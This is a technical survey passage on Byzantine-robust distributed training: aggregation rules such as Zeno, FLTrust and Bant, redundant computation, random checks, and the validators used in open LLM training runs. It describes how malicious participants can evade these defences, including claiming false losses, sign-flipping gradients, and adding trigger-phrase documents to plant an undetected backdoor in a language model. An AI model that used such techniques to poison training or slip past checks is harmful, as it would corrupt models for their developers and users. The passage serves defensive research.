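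Most robust rules give equal weight to all the updates they keep, which may leave some classes under-represented. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026) let the server learn a weight for each client during training. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends the trial model to the clients, which return their losses and gradients on it. It raises the weights of clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average and lowers those of clients with high losses. It then sets all but the s largest weights to zero, caps the rest, and takes the real step.

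Parsa and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods on two datasets under five attacks, especially when clients' data differ greatly and many clients are malicious. Their method needs two exchanges per round and clients that stay throughout training, such as hospitals or banks. The proof assumes a limit on the length of malicious updates, which the server can enforce by clipping, and bounds on how much honest clients' losses and gradients differ. Clients report their own losses, and a higher loss lowers a client's weight, so a malicious client can raise its weight by claiming a loss of zero. An honest client with unusual data may be given less weight because the model fits its data poorly.

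A single model may be wrong for clients whose data differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the clients share only the layers that turn an input into features, and each client fits its own final layer, or head, to its data. The server applies a robust rule to the updates for the shared layers and never receives the heads. Once the shared layers are right, every honest client can fit its data with its own head, so the honest gradients for the shared layers all approach zero and differ only through noise. The bound therefore has no persistent error from heterogeneity, much as when G is zero.

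This requires one set of features that suits every honest client, enough variety among the clients to identify those features, and enough examples at each client to fit a head. The proof also assumes that each client fits its head exactly. A hospital with thousands of records would probably have enough examples, but many phones would not. A client with unusual preferences still gets its own model if the server discards its updates, but that model will lack any features the client needs that few others use.

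## A server with a small trusted dataset

In the earlier example, where half the workers send 0 and half send 1,000, a few clean data points can show the server which half to trust. Suppose the server computes its own gradient from those points and gets 3, with a typical error of 10. It can then discard the 1,000s, even if 99 of 100 workers sent them. An attacker could still send 8, which is within the server's own error. The server no longer needs an honest majority, but it does need clean data that resembles the honest workers' data.

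### Zeno: trying out each update

One way to use the examples is to apply each update to a copy of the model and measure how much the loss falls, as some open projects for training language models now do. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave each update u the score

score(u) = L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here L is the average loss on the server's examples, x the current parameters, γ the learning rate and ρ a small constant. The last term penalises long updates, because a short false update does less harm and honest updates can cancel it more easily. The server averages the n − b updates with the highest scores, and the operator has to set b to at least f.

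For example, suppose the model has one parameter, currently x = 1, and L is x²/2, so the true gradient is 1. Two of seven workers are honest and send 0.9 and 1.0, and the other five are Byzantine and send −20. The median is −20. With γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005, the honest updates score about 0.09 each and the Byzantine ones −4.2, so with b = 5 Zeno returns the honest average of 0.95. If the Byzantine workers send 5 instead, their updates score 0.36 and Zeno selects two of them. But applying their average moves x from 1 to 0.5, closer to the minimum than the honest updates would.

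This works without an honest majority because false updates can only push honest ones down the ranking. The highest score overall is at least the highest honest score, the second highest is at least the second highest honest score, and so on. Since b is at least f, every selected update has an honest counterpart that scored no higher. The argument holds with only one honest worker. The server draws its examples after the updates have arrived, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to those examples.

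Xie and colleagues also claim that a single example per round is enough in theory, because the size of the server's sample does not appear in their bound. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, AAAI 2026) identifies a mistake in the proof. The proof treats the sample's loss at the new model as an unbiased estimate of the true loss, but the server chose that model because it did well on the same sample. *Bant*'s analysis of a similar method includes an error term that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of trusted examples.

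Small samples worked in experiments. Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 20 workers, 12 of them faulty, and used four images per round to score the updates. When the faulty workers reversed their gradients, averaging, the median and Krum all diverged. Zeno did not, although it learned more slowly than training without faults. But the server drew new images every round, and it had access to the entire training set even when the workers held different data. That suits volunteer computing, where the organiser owns the data and hands out the work, but not training across hospitals or phones.

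### FLTrust: comparing directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a fixed trusted dataset. In each round the server trains on it as though it were a client, which gives the server an update g₀ of its own. Each client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update gᵢ and g₀, with negative values set to zero:

tᵢ = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖))

The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

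g = (1 / Σtᵢ) · Σ tᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ

The table works this out for three clients and a server update of (5, 0).

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine | Weight | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
| B | (6, −8) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (3, −4) |
| C, malicious | (−30, 40) | 50 | −0.6 | 0 | (−3, 4) |

The weighted sum is (5, 0). Dividing by the total weight of 1.4 gives (3.57, 0), whereas the plain average is (−6.67, 11.67). If C knows the rule, it can send (3, 4) instead, which gets a weight of 0.6 and changes the result to (3.4, 1.2), so C can still push the model sideways but cannot reverse the step.

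That holds for any number of malicious clients. The inner product of the result with the server's update is

⟨g, g₀⟩ = ‖g₀‖² · Σtᵢ² / Σtᵢ

which is positive as long as any client has a positive weight. The step therefore always points less than 90 degrees away from g₀, and it is never longer than g₀. Unlike Zeno, FLTrust needs no estimate of f. But if g₀ is itself a poor estimate of the true gradient, a step that agrees with g₀ may still raise the clients' loss.

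The rule also limits what honest clients can contribute. In a model with a single parameter, every cosine is 1 or −1, so FLTrust returns exactly g₀ whenever at least one client's update has the same sign as g₀, and the clients add nothing. In larger models, clients contribute through directions other than that of g₀.

Cao and colleagues prove a bound for strongly convex losses and any number of malicious clients. The remaining error is of order √(d/N), where N is the number of trusted examples. Training on those N examples alone gives an error of the same order, so the theorem does not show that the clients help. The evidence for that comes from experiments. As stated, the theorem also cannot hold for very small learning rates, because it implies steady progress even when the model barely moves.

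### How FLTrust did in tests

Cao and colleagues gave the server 100 trusted examples and made 20% of the clients malicious. Most tests had 100 clients with different mixtures of classes. In one attack designed against FLTrust, the attackers knew every update, including the server's, and searched for the directions that would do the most damage. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions under the worst of four attacks intended to raise the error.

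| Data | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack | Krum, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4 | 5 | 6 | 23 | 91 |
| Pictures of clothing | 10 | 11 | 14 | 34 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 | 18 | 20 | 72 | 90 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 10 | 10 | 13 | 55 | 95 |
| Phone sensor readings | 3 | 4 | 5 | 36 | 22 |

The comparison gave the older rules one advantage, because they were configured with the exact number of malicious clients. A backdoor attack succeeded on at most 3% of inputs under FLTrust.

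Both parts of the formula mattered. When the researchers kept negative cosines, the error on MNIST was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without the rescaling, a malicious client could multiply its backdoored update by a large number, and the error under that attack reached 94%.

Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust still worked on MNIST with up to 90% malicious clients. But under an attack designed against FLTrust, they found that the error stayed close to that of averaging without an attack only up to about 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset.

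These trusted sets had the same mixture of classes as the clients' combined data. The researchers then drew a growing share of the 100 images from one class. The table gives the error rates; random guessing would give 90%.

| Share of trusted images from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, designed attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
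| 40% | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100% | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A server whose trusted images mostly show the digit 1 computes an update that mostly improves recognition of 1s. Updates from honest clients with other digits then have a small or negative cosine similarity to the server's update, so those clients lose influence. FLTrust tolerated a moderate imbalance, but in the worst cases it failed even when every client was honest.

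Other ways of comparing updates with g₀ can be stricter. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe a rule called Balance, which accepts an update only if its distance from g₀ is less than a multiple of g₀'s length that shrinks as training proceeds. If the multiple were 1, Balance would accept client A's update in the example above, at a distance of 3.2 from g₀, but reject honest client B's, at 8.1.

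### Heart recordings from five hospitals

Molodtsov and colleagues tested a trusted dataset that came from outside the clients. Five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 electrocardiograms, trained a network to detect heart abnormalities. The server had 100 recordings from PTB-XL, a public collection.

Bant weights each client by its share of the total fall in loss on the trusted data. An honest update may raise this loss by chance, so the server averages the weights with those from earlier rounds. It still leaves out any update that raises the loss in the current round. A variant, AutoBant, searches for the combination of weights that lowers the trusted loss most. AutoBant fits n weights, one per client, to the trusted data instead of the model's d parameters, so it needs fewer examples than training would.

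The proofs require at least one honest worker, and the server itself counts as a worker. They also assume that honest workers' data are similar:

‖∇fᵢ − ∇f‖² ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ · ‖∇f‖²

where ∇fᵢ is the true gradient of honest worker i, ∇f is the average gradient, and δ₂ is at most 1/12. This resembles the (G, B)-dissimilarity of Allouah and colleagues, but it applies to each honest worker separately. The final squared gradient can be as large as 3δ₁ plus the error from the limited trusted sample. The proof for Bant covers only convex losses, while the one for AutoBant also covers non-convex losses.

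The table gives results for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The measure is the geometric mean of the share of affected patients detected and the share of unaffected patients correctly identified as unaffected, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | No attack | False labels, 3 of 5 hospitals | Random updates, 3 of 5 | Reversed updates, 4 of 5 | Small shifts, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
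| Averaging | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Zeno | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| FLTrust | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Bant | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Bant did well on this measure, but its F1 score, which penalises false alarms more heavily, fell from 0.83 to 0.68 under the reversal attack.

FLTrust's failures are harder to explain. The small shifts come from *A Little Is Enough*, an attack that Cao and colleagues had not tried, and a shifted update can easily keep a positive cosine. But reversed updates should have been easy to reject. The four malicious hospitals sent the honest update multiplied by −0.5, which gets a positive weight only if g₀ points away from the honest update. Molodtsov and colleagues blame a reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's formula doesn't require one.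 The gradient from 100 public recordings may often have pointed the wrong way. Yet Bant and FLTrust should accept much the same updates, because for small steps an update lowers the loss on the trusted data exactly when it has a positive cosine with the server's full step on those data. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since Bant also used Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately.

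### Does good judgement make collaboration pointless?

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that anyone who can judge updates well has little to learn from the other participants. It measures what a participant could gain as "learning potential", the difference between a model trained on everyone's data and one trained on the participant's data alone. It applies the same idea to a server.

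Some rules, such as Zeno, test an update's effect on the loss or error. The server can estimate that effect only as well as its sample represents all the data. If the sample estimates the loss of every possible model to within ε, then training on that sample alone produces a model whose loss is within 2ε of the best, so the server does not need the other participants' updates.

Raynal and Troncoso consider rules that measure distance from a reference, and imagine a participant who can choose the reference and the threshold so well that the rule never makes a mistake. That participant could build a good model alone by trying possible updates until one passed. They concede that this search is inefficient, and nobody could carry it out for a model with a million parameters. A defence can also make some mistakes and still be useful.

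The argument about samples also has a gap: a sample that is accurate for every possible model is sufficient for judging updates but not necessary, because the server needs to be accurate only about the updates it receives. Suppose the gradient of a single example varies with standard deviation s in every direction. From N examples, the server can estimate how steeply the loss changes along one given direction with an error of about s/√N. To find the best direction, it has to estimate all d coordinates of the gradient, and the error is s√(d/N). With 100 examples and a million parameters, these errors are 0.1s and 100s. Judging a proposed update can therefore take far less data than finding a good one, as long as the attacker did not choose the update to suit the server's examples.

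In FLTrust's MNIST experiments, 100 trusted images were enough to judge the clients' updates but too few to train a good model. Training on those images alone gave an error of 21%. Using the clients' updates reduced the error to 5%, or 6% under the worst attack in the paper's results table.

The conflict arises when the trusted data lack some kinds of cases. If the server has no cases of a rare disease, it cannot judge updates about that disease, which are the updates it most needs from others. When Raynal and Troncoso gave a judge of updates images of more and more of the ten MNIST digits, its judgement improved sharply only once it had images of eight. FLTrust's failures with unbalanced trusted sets fit the same pattern.

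A small sample is also too coarse to reliably distinguish slightly harmful updates from harmless ones. When updates were judged on a tenth of MNIST, sampled evenly, two loss-based rules accepted 32% and 37% of the harmful ones. Many of these may have been only slightly harmful, because all participants were honest and "harmful" meant any update that did worse than a reference on the full dataset. But slight harm can accumulate, and small repeated shifts are hardest to detect late in training, when the gradient may be small compared with the server's error of s/√N.

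The measure a server uses to score updates also matters. In another experiment by Raynal and Troncoso, two of ten participants attacked a model for diagnosing diabetes, and the aggregation rules compared only distances. The final model predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Because most patients in the test data did not have diabetes, its error rate was 32%, the same as the best result in the study they were reproducing. A server that scored updates by their error rate on similarly unbalanced trusted data might not have noticed the attack.

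### Who can obtain trusted data

A federated server cannot simply take its trusted examples from the clients. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) describe an attack in which each compromised device works alone, using only its own data and the models it has received from the server. They report that the attack defeats eight defences. They acknowledge that a trusted dataset can help a server against such attacks, but object that federated learning does not allow the server to store any client data.

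The objection does not apply if the data come from elsewhere. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had its employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for next-word prediction, and that a company can hire people to label digits. Collecting examples by hand is often affordable because 100 may be enough. The hospitals' server used public recordings. Examples from the internet are riskier because an attacker or an employee may have poisoned them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if its trusted data are poisoned.

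Making sure that the examples are representative is harder. A group of hospitals could ask some patients for permission to share their records, but patients with rare conditions would be few and easier to identify. Google's employees may not write like its users, and a server that cannot read the users' messages cannot directly measure the difference. It cannot check which case in the table of class shares applies to it, and the same method could have an error of 6% or 90% depending on the case.

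## A trainer who assigns the data but does not own the machines

An organisation that trains a language model on public web text holds all the training data, so it can easily find trusted examples, but it may lack computers. If strangers supply the machines, any machine may send back false results. The trainer still decides which machine processes which examples, and anyone with the same examples can repeat the work.

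### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has 2f + 1 workers compute every gradient, where f is the largest number of Byzantine workers the system must tolerate. With f = 2, five workers process the same examples. If the correct result is 1.0, at least three of them send exactly 1.0, and the server takes the majority value.

Four workers would not be enough, because the vote would be tied if two sent 1.0 and two sent −20. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the exact sum of the gradients with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each, however the workers encode their answers.

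Suppose 45 workers share a batch of 180 examples. In ordinary training, each worker processes four. With f = 2, DRACO forms nine groups of five and assigns each group 20 examples, all of which every member processes. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the nine results. The workers compute 900 gradients instead of 180, which is five times the work.

A second version, the cyclic code, arranges the examples in a circle. Each worker processes 2f + 1 neighbouring examples and sends one weighted sum of their gradients. The weights are chosen so that correct sums satisfy certain equations. False sums violate these equations in a pattern that identifies the workers who sent them, and the server then reconstructs the total from the remaining workers' sums. This version also works when the number of workers is not a multiple of 2f + 1.

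Both versions produce the same model as training without an attack, so any convergence proof for ordinary training still applies. They need no assumption about noise, because workers in the same group use the same sample, and none about heterogeneity, because the server never compares workers that processed different examples. The lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on κ exists because honest workers may send different vectors. In DRACO, honest workers with the same task must send the same vector, so if two workers with the same task send different vectors, at least one is faulty.

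That proof requires repeatable computation. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and two types of graphics processor may compute slightly different values for the same gradient. Three honest workers might then send three different vectors, leaving the vote without a majority. The server could accept vectors that nearly match, but an attacker could then send a slightly wrong vector that falls within the tolerance. Workers in the same group must also use the same random choices in training, such as which neurons to switch off temporarily.

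The method cannot work when data must stay with their owners. With f = 2, each hospital would have to give its records to four others. If it kept them, nobody could check its gradient. Even with shared records, the vote would verify only the computation, and a hospital that supplied false records would get a unanimous and correct gradient of false data. (Partition voting does the opposite: it gives each example to only one model, so that a bad example can corrupt only one vote.)

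The amount of redundant computation also grows with the number of attackers. If a tenth of 100 workers may be Byzantine, 21 workers must compute each gradient, so every worker processes 21% of the batch. Adding machines hardly speeds up training if the Byzantine share stays the same, because with 1,000 workers each one still processes 20% of the batch.

Chen and colleagues measured the time per step for ResNet-152, a large image network, on 45 rented machines, five of which sent a constant false vector. The table gives the times in seconds.

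| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, majority vote | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

DRACO took about thirteen times as long as averaging to compute the gradients but only about a quarter of the geometric median's total time. The comparison probably favors DRACO too much, because one Weiszfeld pass takes about as long as an average (a tenth of a second here), and Pillutla and colleagues needed only three to five passes. Slow communication also hid much of DRACO's extra computation. On CIFAR-10 with reversed gradients, however, DRACO reached 90% accuracy, which the geometric median did not, even with only one attacker among 45 machines.

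### Checking a random sample of the work

A trainer that can ban cheats does not have to repeat every computation. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol with no central server, in which peers check a random sample of one another's work. Each peer combines one slice of the gradient vector for everyone, using centered clipping to limit the damage cheats can do in a single step.

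A public random seed determines which examples each peer uses, so anyone with the data can reproduce its gradient. The checks work as follows:

1. Before the peers exchange gradients, each one publishes a hash of its own, a short code that commits it to those exact values.
2. After the step, the peers jointly generate a random number that no one can predict or control. It selects one or more validators and a peer for each to check.
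3. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of contributing one of its own at the next step. If the hashes differ, it accuses the target.
4. All the peers then repeat the disputed computation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

A peer could also cheat when it combines its slice. The correct output v of centered clipping is the point at which the clipped differences cancel:

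Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖gᵢ − v‖) = 0

Only the peer combining the slice has all the gradients gᵢ, so each peer multiplies its own clipped difference by the same random vector and publishes the result. If these numbers do not add up to zero, someone has cheated. The peers draw the random vector only after the combining peer has committed to its result, so it cannot choose an error that would still make the numbers add up to zero.

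The protocol requires that every peer have access to all the training data and that fewer than half of the peers be Byzantine. Under these conditions, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that an attacker can, on average, cheat only a limited number of times before the other peers ban it. If the target accuracy is high enough, training takes about as many steps as it would without attackers. The proof assumes well-behaved gradient noise, and a variant of the method handles noise with heavier tails.

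They tested the protocol on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of them Byzantine. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker starts at about 4% per step, so the attacker would last about 27 steps on average. The peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Two validators among 16 peers use an eighth of the computing power, whereas DRACO would need 15 copies of every gradient to tolerate seven attackers.

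Random checks allow some damage before they expose the attacker. When Gorbunov and colleagues trained a language model, ALBERT-large, with seven attackers among 16 machines, some attacks raised the loss sharply. The model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the same loss from scratch. They left both 2019 attacks out of this test because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step.

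A banned attacker may return under a new name or register many names at once. The proposed remedy requires newcomers to compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before their work counts. This makes attackers' influence depend on their computing power, but it does not identify them.

### Covenant-72B and the Gauntlet mechanism

Work passes a recomputation check only if it was done exactly as prescribed. A participant that processed extra data or found better settings would fail, even though its update might be more useful. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, therefore proposed Gauntlet, which scores updates by their effect on the model and pays participants accordingly. They first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

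*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which produced a language model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants needed no approval to join, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. The Bittensor blockchain handled registration and payment. In each round, a peer spent 20 minutes training its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then uploaded a heavily compressed update. The peers then downloaded the selected updates and averaged them. This is close to federated averaging, except that the training data were public web text.

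A machine called the validator selects the updates. Its main test is to apply an update to a copy of the current model and measure how much the loss falls, which is Zeno's score without the penalty for the update's length. The trial step is smaller than the training step because a single peer's update is noisier than an average, so a large step could raise the loss even if the update is good.

A peer can earn a positive score without doing any work, because uploads are visible to all and it can copy someone else's update. It can also register twice and send the same update under both names. The validator therefore assigns data to each peer and measures the update on both the assigned data and other data. If an update lowers the loss by 0.028 on the assigned data and by 0.020 on the other data, the difference suggests that the peer trained on its assigned data. A copied update should do no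 better on the copier's assigned data than on other data.

One comparison may come out either way by chance, so the validator keeps a running average:

new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) · (+1 if the gain on assigned data is larger, −1 if it is smaller)

With γ = 0.9, a peer whose μ starts at zero reaches 0.65 after ten passes in a row. For a copier, passes and failures roughly cancel, so μ stays near zero.

The validator also has to compare peers over time, but it can test only a few in each round, and scores vary so much between rounds that averaging them would be misleading. The order of the peers within a round is more consistent, so the validator feeds that order into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. OpenSkill updates each peer's rating as if the peers had played a match. In the 2025 version, a peer's final score is μ multiplied by its rating. The peers with the highest scores enter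 the average with equal weight, and the rest have no influence on the model.

The validator runs checks that take less computation on more of the peers. It checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the peer's copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 version, each peer sends two values from every block of parameters for the last of these checks. Each failed check multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce μ by about three quarters.

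Finally, Covenant-72B scales the updates relative to their median length before averaging them. If most updates have a length of about 1 and one has a length of 50, scaling stops the long one from dominating the average.

### Which parts need the data

| Part of Gauntlet | Main purpose | What the validator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before and after | Reject harmful updates | Separate updates, the model and training data |
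| Assigned against other data | Detect copying | The same, plus a record of who received which data |
| Running ranking | Smooth out chance | The loss scores and lasting identities |
| Fast checks | Remove late or outdated peers | The uploads and the current model |
| Scaling by median length | Limit oversized updates | Separate updates only |

Scaling is the only part of Gauntlet that is robust aggregation in the sense of the earlier sections, and it is a weak form. Suppose 19 of 20 peers are honest and send the same vector v, while the other sends −v. All the vectors have the same length, so scaling changes nothing, and the average is 0.9v. An (f, κ)-robust rule would have to return exactly v, because the honest updates have no variance. Gauntlet relies on the loss test to keep −v out of the average.

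The loss test is possible because the validator holds the training data. A validator for a group of hospitals could at best use a small trusted dataset, which has the difficulties already described. It could not compare assigned data with other data, because it would have neither.

The test also has gaps when the data are available. In the run with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator could score five peers per round, but the average included 15, so at least ten of the averaged updates had not passed a loss test in that round. A peer could earn a high rating and then send a harmful update. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a peer may do damage before the validator can lower its weight, and that some malicious behaviour may escape detection.

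A backdoor could be hard to detect with these tests, since none of them is designed to find one. A peer could train properly on its assigned text and add documents that contain a trigger phrase. Its update would still lower the loss on ordinary text and do best on the assigned data. The backdoor might not survive averaging with other peers' updates.

The validator also has to be honest. In the 2025 version, several validators set the payments jointly, but the one with the most tokens at stake chose which updates to average. Peers therefore had to trust that validator, much as clients trust the server in federated learning, but they did not have to trust one another.

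### What Covenant-72B shows about robustness

*Covenant-72B* compares its model with K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which their developers trained in ordinary datacentres, and with INTELLECT-1, which approved participants trained over the internet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
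|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
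| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B did better than both datacentre models on two of the seven tests and worse than both on four. The models differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of open participation. Also, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and newer models of that size are much stronger. Still, open participation did not prevent the project from training a large and reasonably capable model.

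The benchmark results are much weaker evidence that Gauntlet withstands attacks. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates at each step and 16.9 contributed to the model, so the validator left out about 31% of submissions. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run. A peer might have been left out for a slow connection, a copied update or a low ranking. Nobody knows how many peers were malicious, so nobody can calculate what share of them Gauntlet caught. If no one tried to sabotage the run, a weaker filter would have produced much the same benchmark results.

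The run tested Gauntlet against participants who wanted to earn money and so had a reason to copy work or cut corners. Enough of them did useful work for training to succeed. But participants who want to be paid have little reason to damage the model, and a saboteur may not care about payment. Benchmark scores also would not reveal a successful backdoor.

A controlled attack would show more, because the researchers could make known peers malicious, choose their strategy, and compare the result with a run without attackers. The simulations in the 2025 paper used known peers, but none were malicious. One peer processed twice as much data as normal, and another was three rounds behind. Gauntlet correctly rated the first above an ordinary peer and the second below it.

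### When each machine holds only part of the model

Few volunteers own eight B200 processors. Pipeline training reduces the hardware each volunteer needs by splitting the model's layers into stages and placing each stage on different machines. A machine receives the previous stage's output, called activations, processes it and passes the result on. Gradients travel back through the stages.

A malicious worker in the third stage can send false activations to the fourth, so every later stage computes from bad input and honest workers there may look faulty. A robust rule can combine the parameter gradients of workers that hold the same stage, but it does not check what passes between stages. Running every computation twice would expose a false result, but the repeated work would use half of the computing power.

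Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted machines called verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it and checks how far each new vector lies from that average, without repeating any of the stages' work. It uses four measures of distance, including the share of entries whose sign has changed.

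SENTINEL sets the limits from recent honest behaviour. If the middle half of past distances lay between 0.9 and 1.1, with a median of 1.0, the usual statistical rule would allow 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median and flag anything outside 0.7 to 1.3. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one, and reduces the count after 100 steps without a violation. If a worker sends bad activations, the verifier also alerts later stages so that they do not flag honest workers.

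A verifier needs no training examples, but SENTINEL makes other demands. All traffic between the stages has to pass through the verifiers. The first and last stages have to be honest, as do all workers during a warm-up period of about 1,000 steps, and every other stage needs an honest majority. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious workers the system can contain if it assigns workers to stages at random. With p stages of r workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers is no more than

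pr/2 − p · √( (r/2) · ln(p/ε) )

With 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 0.05, this allows 528 malicious workers out of 1,600. Most of the tests used 16 stages of only eight workers, for which the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. These tests instead used a fixed number of attackers in each stage.

Unlike Covenant-72B, SENTINEL was tested against controlled attacks. In the main tests, 128 workers trained a model with 600 million parameters, and a quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious. The table shows some of the results. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. The F1 score is 100% only if SENTINEL bans every attacker and no honest worker.

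| Attack | Final loss, no checks | Final loss, SENTINEL | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 94% |
| Gradients replaced by random values | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Subtle noise in gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 88% |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Signs of 1% of gradient entries flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

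SENTINEL stopped the most destructive attacks but missed every attack that only changed the signs of gradients, probably because honest gradients vary around an average near zero, so a reversed gradient lies about as far from the average as the original. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and they prove that the remaining error is proportional to the detection threshold. But a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means the model gives the correct next token about 16% less probability on average (geometric mean), and the tests lasted only 5,000 steps.

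SENTINEL caught every attacker that knew the method and slowly steered its vectors away from the running average. Results were less consistent with larger models. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. With 1.2 billion parameters and delayed activations, it caught every attacker, but five of every eight workers it flagged were honest.

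### Agora: checks at admission

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a public training run from the same organisation, Pluralis Research. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the final loss was close to that of a reference run in a datacentre.

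Agora relies heavily on controlling who may take part. A service called the Authorizer checks a machine's speed and connection, identifies its owner and verifies that it runs an unmodified copy of the training program. It then issues a short-lived signed credential, so the operator can exclude a malicious participant by refusing to renew it. Contributors can hold only the middle stages of the model, while Pluralis runs the first and last.

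Agora regularly averages the parameters of workers that hold the same stage. Only Pluralis's own machines calculate the average, so a contributor cannot falsify the result but can still send false parameters. It is an ordinary average, weighted by the number of examples each worker has processed. As in federated averaging, each worker reports its own count, so one running altered software could claim a larger weight. The software check therefore has to provide much of the protection that a robust rule would otherwise provide, and it has to do so on machines that their owners control.

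Avraham and colleagues shut down up to five contributors in one stage while it was averaging, and more than 90% of the data still got through. In another test they shut down four of the machines that calculate the average, and later rounds were complete again. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same kind of failure in a different pipeline system. Other machines can detect and work around one that stops responding, but these shutdown tests did not include a Byzantine machine, which responds on time with a plausible but false vector.

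## A server that sees only the sum of the updates

Most of the rules so far require the server to read each client's update, but an update can reveal the data behind it. With the simple word-count model mentioned earlier, it reveals which words a user has typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the same is true of common neural networks for predicting the next word.

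An update can leak images too. Suppose part of a network computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from two pixel values, and δ is the rate at which the loss changes with z. The gradients for w₁, w₂ and b are then δx₁, δx₂ and δ. If a client sends −0.1, −0.45 and −0.5, dividing the first two by the third gives the pixels, 0.2 and 0.9. This is harder when an update combines many examples, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct clients' data from their gradients.

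Averaging requires only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation gives the server nothing else.

### Masks that cancel

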